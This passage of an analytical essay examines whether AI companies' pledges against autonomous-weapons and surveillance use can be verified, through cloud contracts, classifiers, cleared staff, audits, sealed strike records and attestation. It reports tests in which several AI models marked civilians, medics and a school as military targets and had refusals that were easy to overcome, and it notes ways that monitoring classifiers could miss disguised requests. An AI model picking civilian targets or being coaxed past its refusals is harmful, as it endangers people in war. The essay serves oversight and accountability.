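On 25 September 2025, seven weeks after the Guardian's report, Microsoft announced that it had disabled specific subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services, for one unit in the ministry. The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a republished Guardian article, identifies the unit as Unit 8200.

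By then the unit had apparently moved the recordings out of the Netherlands. The Guardian's sources said this happened in early August, within days of the first report. The archive had held as much as 8,000 terabytes, and intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon answered the Guardian's questions about this. If the sources are right, the unit had already started replacing Microsoft's service when Microsoft withdrew it.

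The cut-off couldn't reverse any arrest or air strike that had relied on the recordings. It also left most of Microsoft's business with the ministry in place. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* confirms that the ministry still buys software, professional services, Azure storage and computing, and AI services such as translation. Those services may be harmless, but Microsoft can see no more of how the ministry uses them than it could before.

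Still, the decision had some value. The unit lost tools it paid for and had to move a huge archive at short notice. Microsoft also showed that a large supplier can enforce its terms against a defence ministry during a war.

Microsoft's follow-up measures partly address the failure to pass information up. The company plans stricter reviews before it signs national-security contracts and closer oversight of how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States. It has also opened a channel for staff to report suspected misuse of its technology anonymously. The channel could work better than more logging, because an engineer who talks to the customer every day may hear about a purpose that storage figures would not reveal. But an engineer who has promised a government secrecy may be unable to use the channel legally.

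### The terms of Project Nimbus

Google and Amazon seem to have signed away much of the power that Microsoft used. Their joint $1.2 billion contract with the Israeli government, Project Nimbus, also covers the military. The exact terms of service are confidential, and most of what is publicly known comes from a contract overview that Israel published and internal documents that reached journalists.

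The published overview states that specially adjusted terms of service are "the only terms that shall apply". It also lets the government use any service in the suppliers' catalogues in any way, according to The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024). Before Google won the contract, one of its lawyers warned executives that the terms weren't negotiable and that Israel could change them unilaterally. The lawyer also expected that Google could hardly ever sue for damages if the government broke the rules on permitted use.

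Google also expected "very limited visibility" into how the Israeli government would use its software, according to an internal report from early 2021 described in The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025). It couldn't restrict what kinds of information the defence ministry or the security service moved to the cloud. Customers could use the services for anything that didn't violate the law that applied to them, so the terms amount to an all-lawful-purposes clause under Israeli law.

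Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy that Google hired to assess the deal, recommended withholding AI tools from the Israeli military. Google probably could not have done this, because the contract gave the government access to its whole catalogue.

The contract also makes it difficult for the companies to leave. According to a second internal report, written after Google won, Israel can extend the contract to as long as 23 years. A lawyer at Israel's finance ministry told reporters that the tender requirements prevented the companies from ever ending the service. The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink*, a republished +972 article, cites leaked documents that bar Google and Amazon from imposing sanctions like Microsoft's, even if the companies' policies change. If Unit 8200 moved its recordings to Amazon and Nimbus covers them, Amazon may have no contractual right to do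 what Microsoft did.

Google insists that its terms of service and acceptable use policy govern Nimbus. This may be partly true, since the second report suggests that Israel agreed to the acceptable use policy. But Google's staff understood that policy as a safeguard against things like computer viruses and sexual images, and according to the report, the government's requirements would override Google's terms if the two conflicted.

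Google also agreed to set up a "Classified Team" of Israeli employees with security clearances. The team trains with government security agencies and receives information from Israel that it can't share with Google. An employee on this team might learn exactly what the military is doing with a service but be unable to tell the executives who could object to it.

### What OpenAI's safeguards could detect

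OpenAI claims much more control under its 2026 agreement with the Pentagon. It says the agreement will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. The claim rests on three safeguards, which differ in the violations they could detect.

The first is cloud-only delivery. OpenAI doesn't put its models on "edge devices", meaning computers in the field, such as those inside drones. Keeping the model in a data centre gives OpenAI something to monitor and stops the Pentagon from loading a copy into a munition, though it detects nothing by itself. OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. That is largely true of a drone flying through heavy jamming, but less true of the gun that guards the invented army's base, because a cable could connect the gun to a data centre. A cloud model could also pick targets before launch for missiles that need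 no link afterwards.

When the deal was announced, OpenAI wasn't yet on Amazon's cloud, which the government uses, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. The owner of whichever cloud the Pentagon chooses may become another company between OpenAI and the user.

The second safeguard is the software OpenAI runs around the model, including classifiers it can update. These could catch an analyst who asks the model to steer a drone onto a target or openly asks it to compile files on American citizens. They would probably miss the instruction to sort a table of 20 unnamed rows.

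The classifiers also can't detect some of the facts on which the contract depends. Applying the contract's limit on autonomous weapons requires knowing whether a person reviews the output and whether law or policy requires human control, and the request may not include either fact. OpenAI maintains that the contract holds the Pentagon to the weapons and surveillance rules in force at signing, even if those rules change later. The published wording only partly supports this, because it gives a date for the Pentagon's directive in a sentence about testing but none for the rules on human control.

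The third safeguard is human staff. OpenAI says engineers with security clearances will help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers will also be involved. These staff could ask what a task is for, which no classifier can do, and notice that a tool built for one office has spread to another.

A supplier's cleared employees can't read every request. Suppose the army sends 50,000 requests a day and 50 of them break the contract. An engineer who reads one randomly chosen request a minute for eight hours gets through 480, about 1%. The chance that at least one of these is a breach is 1 − 0.999⁴⁸⁰, about 38%. After seven such days it is about 97%. A single cleared employee could therefore probably find a persistent breach within a week, provided it is recognisable from the request, but would most likely miss a one-off misuse.

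In its account of the agreement, OpenAI does not say what the cleared staff may tell colleagues without clearance. If they can share very little, they could resemble Google's Classified Team. The engineers may also be slow to accuse the customer of wrongdoing, because their main job is to help it.

A term added to the agreement on 2 March 2026 may be easier to enforce. OpenAI reports that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, can't use its services without a new agreement. A supplier can check which agency holds an account far more easily than it can check why someone wants to find trucks. But it may not notice if an analyst at a permitted office forwards results to one of those agencies.

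OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if it finds a breach. The Pentagon now has several suppliers, so termination might cause the Pentagon only a short delay.

### Secrecy and reliability

Armed forces have serious reasons to resist this monitoring. One is that the logs can reveal their plans. If the army asks the detector to search the same three roads every hour, anyone who reads the requests can guess where it will attack next. An enemy could get the logs by bribing one of the supplier's employees or breaking into its systems, and the times and places would be enough without the images.

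+972 Magazine reports that Israel's justice and finance ministries also feared lawsuits that might force cloud companies abroad to hand over stored data. In 2022, the justice ministry warned that laws in France and Germany could lead to orders restricting services to Israel. The Nimbus contract requires Google to notify Israel about foreign legal scrutiny and to resist requests for access. These terms protect military secrets but also obstruct prosecutors investigating war crimes.

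The objection about reliability concerns the supplier's power to refuse or withdraw. If a classifier blocks 0.5% of legitimate requests, it will block five on a day with 1,000 of them. Staff preparing a target list for next week have time to sort out the mistake, but the crew of the base gun may have only seconds. The D.C. Circuit's majority had a similar fear about Claude. Enemy hackers could also target a remote off switch, and a service that depends on a distant data centre stops working if the connection is lost.

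The objections about secrecy and reliability apply to different powers, so an army and a supplier could settle them separately. Secrecy is a reason not to send live logs to a company's headquarters. It is a weaker argument against keeping them on the classified network, where cleared staff or an independent auditor could read them months later. Even if concerns about reliability rule out letting a filter interrupt a gun defending a base during an attack, the same filter could still record a warning for later review.

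The two sides could also agree on how a supplier may leave. A notice period of 90 days would protect an army from losing a tool in the middle of a battle, and the supplier could refuse new uses in the meantime. But a customer that was breaking the terms would have three months to keep breaking them and to copy its data elsewhere, which reportedly took Unit 8200 only days.

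## How outsiders could check a pledge

A company that finds a breach of its pledge in its own logs may keep quiet, because the customer is paying. Legislators, journalists and investors therefore need evidence that doesn't rely on the company's word. Which evidence they need depends on whether the company claims that its model refuses weapons work, that it hasn't sold the model for such work, or that no customer uses the model that way.

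Any one of these claims can be true while the others are false. The hypothetical vehicle detector can't refuse anything, because it returns boxes for any image it receives, but its supplier may have sold it only to road authorities. A language model may refuse to give the public targets while a defence ministry uses a version with fewer restrictions. An army may buy a model for logistics in good faith and start picking targets with it a year later.

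### Testing whether a model refuses

Outsiders can test refusals with an ordinary account. *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (Vals AI, 17 November 2026) covers a test of 14 models from eight developers. Vals AI evaluates AI models for customers that include parts of the US government.

The researchers, Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov, gave the models three tasks. In the drone task, models marked military targets in mostly computer-generated images of a battlefield in eastern Ukraine. The images also showed civilians, journalists, ambulances and medics. In the survey task, models reported whether people were visible at a series of places. When a model reported people, the researchers showed it a generated image of the same place after a strike. The satellite task used real images of Minab from 2024 and 2025, including the school that American missiles later hit.

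NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* and an Albanian report, Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*, give results for plain requests in the drone task:

| Model | Developer | Responses that marked at least one target |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 78% |
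| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | 78% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 73% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 71% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 17% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 6% |

About half of the models complied when first asked, according to *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (Terrill, 2026). When models did refuse, their refusals were easy to overcome. No filter blocked any request, although the companies that make these models use filters against requests about biological weapons and cyberattacks.

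In the satellite task, the researchers asked each model 32 times to identify military objectives. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school 22 times (69%) and OpenAI's three models never did. With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from about 50% to 84%, and a model that never marked the school might still do so up to 9% of the time. All the trials concern one town, so they are weak evidence about schools elsewhere.

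The companies mostly replied that their rules already forbid these uses. Anthropic called the examples "very clearly" against its rules, and said it bans users it catches and was already building more safeguards. OpenAI said it suspends accounts for such misuse and is developing safeguards for requests involving drones. Google said it hadn't designed its models for such uses and prohibits autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. xAI and DeepSeek didn't respond. According to *ИИ-модели OpenAI, Anthropic и Google при тестировании наводили дроны на скорую* (CNews, 2026, in Russian), the researchers had told several of the companies about the results on 1 November, and say one of them called the problem among the most serious gaps in its protection.

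The replies and the results can both be true, because a usage policy sets out what a company may punish, and its models may still do the forbidden work. If a pledge depends on models refusing that work, the results are strong evidence against relying on several of them.

The Vals AI test is much weaker evidence about armed forces. It covered commercial models, without access to the versions made for governments. It also measured how often the models complied, not how accurate they were, and some of the objects in the images were legitimate targets. Low compliance rates are hard to interpret. CNews reports that OpenAI's models mostly refused or returned empty lists, and an empty list could mean that the model declined or that it found nothing to mark. EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026) reports that the researchers also consider general-purpose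 models too slow at present for live targeting.

Another kind of test measures which targets a model chooses after agreeing to help. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) put three older models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, through 90 simulated crises. All three chose civilian objects as targets, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. A model that agreed to every request but chose only military targets would do well in those simulations and still look alarming in the November test.

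Test results also go out of date. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, marked at least one target in 6% of its satellite responses, while Opus 5.5 did so in 92%. The rate for xAI's Grok fell from 44% to 13%. Jaff and Ozerov link the Claude increase to the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, which describes how Claude should behave. That is plausible, but much else will have changed between the two models. Anyone who relies on refusals needs a new test for each version, and testing the version an army runs would require consent from both the supplier and the army.

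### Contracts and company filings

Contracts are the best evidence of what a company has agreed to sell. The buyer and seller can publish them voluntarily, and a court can sometimes force a government to release them, as happened with the Pentagon's AI agreements. Redactions can hide the important terms. A reseller can also hide them, since its invoice may list only "image analysis software" when the product is the vehicle detector.

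Even a complete contract wouldn't show how the customer behaves. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* says that, without the full text of OpenAI's Pentagon contract, it is hard to say what people will be "in the loop" for. It adds that OpenAI's staff reportedly heard that they "do not get to make operational decisions". With the full text, an outsider could learn which decisions the contract reserves for a person, but not how much time that person had to make them.

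Governments could publish much more without revealing targets or technical weaknesses to an enemy, including the name of each supplier and reseller, the permitted uses, the definition of human approval and the auditor's right of access. They should also disclose research agreements. Anthropic's chief executive said the company had offered to work with the Pentagon on making autonomous weapons more reliable, and a company doing such research could still truthfully say that it had sold no model for use in those weapons.

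A company that sells shares to the public must tell investors about serious risks, and can face lawsuits if it misleads them. *Anthropic’s prospectus* (Overton, 2026), on the website of the charity Action on Armed Violence, argues that Anthropic's share-offering document reveals the limits of AI safeguards and human oversight. An admission like this deserves more trust than an advertisement because it goes against the company's interest. But lawyers write risk disclosures broadly, to cover whatever might go wrong, so these disclosures are poor evidence of any particular sale or use.

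### Whistleblowers

Employees can report things that no contract or log contains, such as what an officer said a tool was really for. They can do this without the consent of the company or the customer, so whistleblowers are useful when both want secrecy. Much of what the public knows about Google's work on Maven and Israel's use of Azure came from leaks.

Someone who leaks classified information risks prison, so many will prefer an official channel, even one that reports to the people they are complaining about. A customer can reduce the risk of a leak by telling very few people. Suppose each person who knows about a forbidden use has a 5% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. If 20 people know, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If only two know, it is about 10%. A year without a complaint is therefore weak evidence that nothing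 is wrong, especially on a secret project.

### Inspectors general and legislatures

The Pentagon's inspector general, an official who audits the department from inside, can see classified files and interview staff without asking the supplier. In principle, this office could compare what a contract permits with what officers do, and check how approval works in practice and whether the software performs as promised. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, warns that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested.

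The Pentagon's inspector general checks compliance with laws, regulations and contracts. A promise on a company's website is none of these, so the office has little reason to investigate it unless the contract includes it. The office is also only partly independent. The defence secretary can stop an inquiry on national-security grounds, though Congress receives notice. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general.

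Legislators can demand documents, question officials in public and withhold money. They don't need the army's consent to ask questions, but they need its cooperation to get useful answers. The army can reply late, reply in a classified annex or answer a narrower question. A committee would learn more by asking how many strikes used the detector's output, and in how many of those nobody had looked at the target beforehand, than by asking whether the army "uses autonomous weapons". The broader question invites an argument about definitions.

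### How large an audit has to be

Auditors with security clearances can check use most directly by reading the requests that the army sends to the model. The army has to grant them access, and the supplier may have to explain its records. Requests to steer a munition would be strong evidence of a breach. If the auditors find no breach, how much they can conclude depends on how many requests they read and how well they recognise a breach.

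Suppose that a share p of all requests break the pledge and that auditors recognise a share d of the breaches they read. If they read n randomly chosen requests, the chance that they find at least one breach is

1 − (1 − p × d)ⁿ

If one request in 1,000 breaks the pledge and the auditors recognise every breach, a random sample of 3,000 requests gives them about a 95% chance (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of finding at least one. If they recognise only a tenth of breaches, they need about 30,000 requests for the same chance. At one request a minute, reviewing the smaller sample takes 50 hours and the larger one 500.

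Auditors may find no breaches in a sample even though some occurred. If auditors who recognise every breach found none in 3,000 requests, they could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about one request in 1,000 breaks the pledge. At the army's rate of 50,000 requests a day, that could still mean nearly 50 breaches a day. If the auditors recognise only a tenth of breaches, the same result is compatible with almost 500 a day.

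Auditors can estimate what share of breaches they recognise by having someone plant known breaches among the requests. They can also concentrate on the riskiest users. If all 50 of the day's breaches come from one targeting office that sends 1,000 requests, auditors who recognise every breach need to read only 59 of that office's requests for a 95% chance of finding one. Auditors who recognise only a tenth of breaches need to read about 600. They might pick the wrong office, so they should also read some requests from everywhere else.

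A sample of requests, however large, cannot reveal a breach that leaves no trace in them, as with the army's search for lorries. An army can also defeat the audit by keeping some requests out of the log or sending them to another supplier. The auditors must therefore draw the sample themselves, from a log that someone has checked against the system's bills or computing records, and they need access to whatever receives the output.

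### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann (2013) consider it virtually impossible to verify that a weapon's software contains no autonomous option, so they would have investigators check how the army used the weapon in particular attacks. Their working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, describes how a state could prove after a strike that a person had ordered it.

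The console would record what the operator saw, the commands it received, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, and codes identifying the operator and commander. The army would keep this record. A device called a "glass box", whose design anyone could inspect, would calculate a hash of the record and store it with the time of the command. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the record. Inspectors from a treaty organisation would collect the hashes on regular visits, without seeing the records.

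Another box on the weapon would detect the shot and record the time. An operator's command recorded at 14:03:20 could have caused a shot at 14:03:50, but not one at 14:02:10. When someone questions a strike, the inspectors would ask for the record and recalculate its hash. If it doesn't match the original hash, somebody changed the file.

This would be much better evidence than a statement that "a human approved the strike". An investigator could see, for example, that an officer had looked at a still image for four seconds. Auditors could also sample the records. If 5% of strikes had no prior human command, a random sample of 59 records would have a 95% chance of including at least one such strike.

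The army has to agree to fit the boxes, register its weapons and open the records, and it could still cheat, for example by leaving some weapons unregistered or telling an operator to approve everything. A hash protects a record only after the box has sealed it, so false video fed to the console would receive a valid seal. Loitering munitions usually destroy themselves and any box on board when they strike. They could transmit their data just before impact, but not through heavy jamming.

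A thief who stole the store of hashes could learn when the army attacked, and how often, from the times stored with them. Gubrud and Altmann say the thief would get only "strings of gibberish", which is true of the hashes but not of the times. Releasing the times to the inspectors months later would reduce this risk.

### Checks built into the hardware

Proposals from 2025 and 2026 for verifying AI agreements often rely on hardware attestation. When a computer loads a model, a secure chip calculates the file's hash and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. An auditor can compare the signed hash with a list of approved versions. In the invented army's case, this comparison would expose the update that doubled the detector's false alarms on civilian vehicles, even if the supplier had called it minor.

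Attestation identifies the software on one machine but doesn't show what anyone does with the output. The machine's owner has to allow it, and everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer. The army could defeat it by extracting the chip's key or by running another copy of the software on a computer without such a chip.

A supplier could also remove the model's ability to recognise military vehicles before handing over an offline copy, and let outsiders test the result. That would make misuse harder, but an army with enough labelled pictures could retrain the model to recognise them.

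Cloud-only delivery is easier to audit, because an auditor can check whether the supplier has handed over any copies. Hiebert quotes a supplier's claim that delivering its models this way ensures they "cannot be integrated directly into weapons systems". That claim rules out only direct integration. Vals AI warns that users could have general-purpose models label large amounts of battlefield footage and then train an autonomous targeting system on the labels. The supplier's claim would still be true, because its model would never leave the data centre. An auditor should therefore look for bulk labelling as well as requests about particular targets.

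### Why missiles are easier to inspect than models

Arms-control treaties vary widely in how much checking they require. Gubrud and Altmann note that the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers have no compliance measures, yet states regularly respect them. The landmine and cluster-munition treaties rely on reports, inquiries and an independent monitoring group. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further, with an international organisation that inspects declared sites.

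Inspection works best when the forbidden thing is large, rare and slow to make. Under New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, each side could make up to 18 inspections a year and count the warheads on a chosen missile. If one side moves a missile to another base, it is missing from the first. But an army could copy its vehicle-detection software to a second computer, perhaps in seconds, and the inspectors' count would still match because the original stayed where it was.

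An engineer can also change the software as soon as the inspectors leave, so a munition that required an officer's approval during the inspection may not require it the next day. Examining the model itself wouldn't reveal what the army intends to do with it, and could expose military secrets, which gives armies a legitimate reason to refuse.

The physical parts of a weapon remain much easier to check. Gubrud and Altmann point out that a ban on all armed vehicles without crews would be easy to verify, because inspectors could see that a vehicle had no room for a crew. A ban only on autonomous firing would be harder to verify, because a permitted weapon and a forbidden one may differ only by a software switch.

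Gubrud and Altmann nevertheless expect states to struggle to hide the large-scale testing that powerful autonomous weapons would need. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, a shorter answer to critics, they argue that attack records, routine inspections and national intelligence would together deter cheating. This is reasonable for a large programme but less so for cheap drones. If the account of the "Terminator" test near Chasiv Yar is true, the experiment needed only ten quadcopters, and the press didn't report it for about two years.

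States that join a treaty can give inspectors a legal right of entry, but an auditor checking a supplier's pledge can enter a military base only if the customer agreed to it. The supplier has the most power to get that agreement before it signs the sales contract.

### A pledge that someone could check

The supplier of the vehicle detector could replace "We do not build autonomous weapons" with this:

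> Until 31 December 2031, we will not supply our vehicle detector, directly or through a reseller, for any weapon that can fire at a target before a named person has approved that target. We will run the detector only on servers where a security-cleared auditor, chosen jointly with the customer, can read every request. Military customers must keep a sealed record of each attack that uses the detector's output and open any record the auditor selects. Every March, the auditor will publish how many requests and attack records it sampled, the share of planted breaches it caught, the real breaches it found and any access it was refused. The auditor decides whether a use breaks this pledge. If a customer's use breaks it, or if a customer refuses the auditor access, we will end that customer's service within 90 days. We will not weaken these terms before they expire.

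This wording makes no exception for defence, so the supplier couldn't sell the detector for the gun at the base gate, which fires without a person approving each target. To make that sale, a company would have to name the gun as an exception. The pledge allows lists of strike targets, as long as a person approves each target before the weapon fires. A company that objects to target lists needs a broader promise, and its auditor would need to see what the army does with the detector's results. A supplier of language models should add that outside testers may examine every version it delivers, including those for governments.

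An army may refuse these terms and buy from someone else. If it accepts them, the auditor might state in its first report that it read 3,000 randomly chosen requests, caught 30 of 50 planted breaches and found no real ones. A reader could then be about 95% confident that fewer than one request in 600 broke the pledge, if the planted breaches were as hard to spot as real ones.
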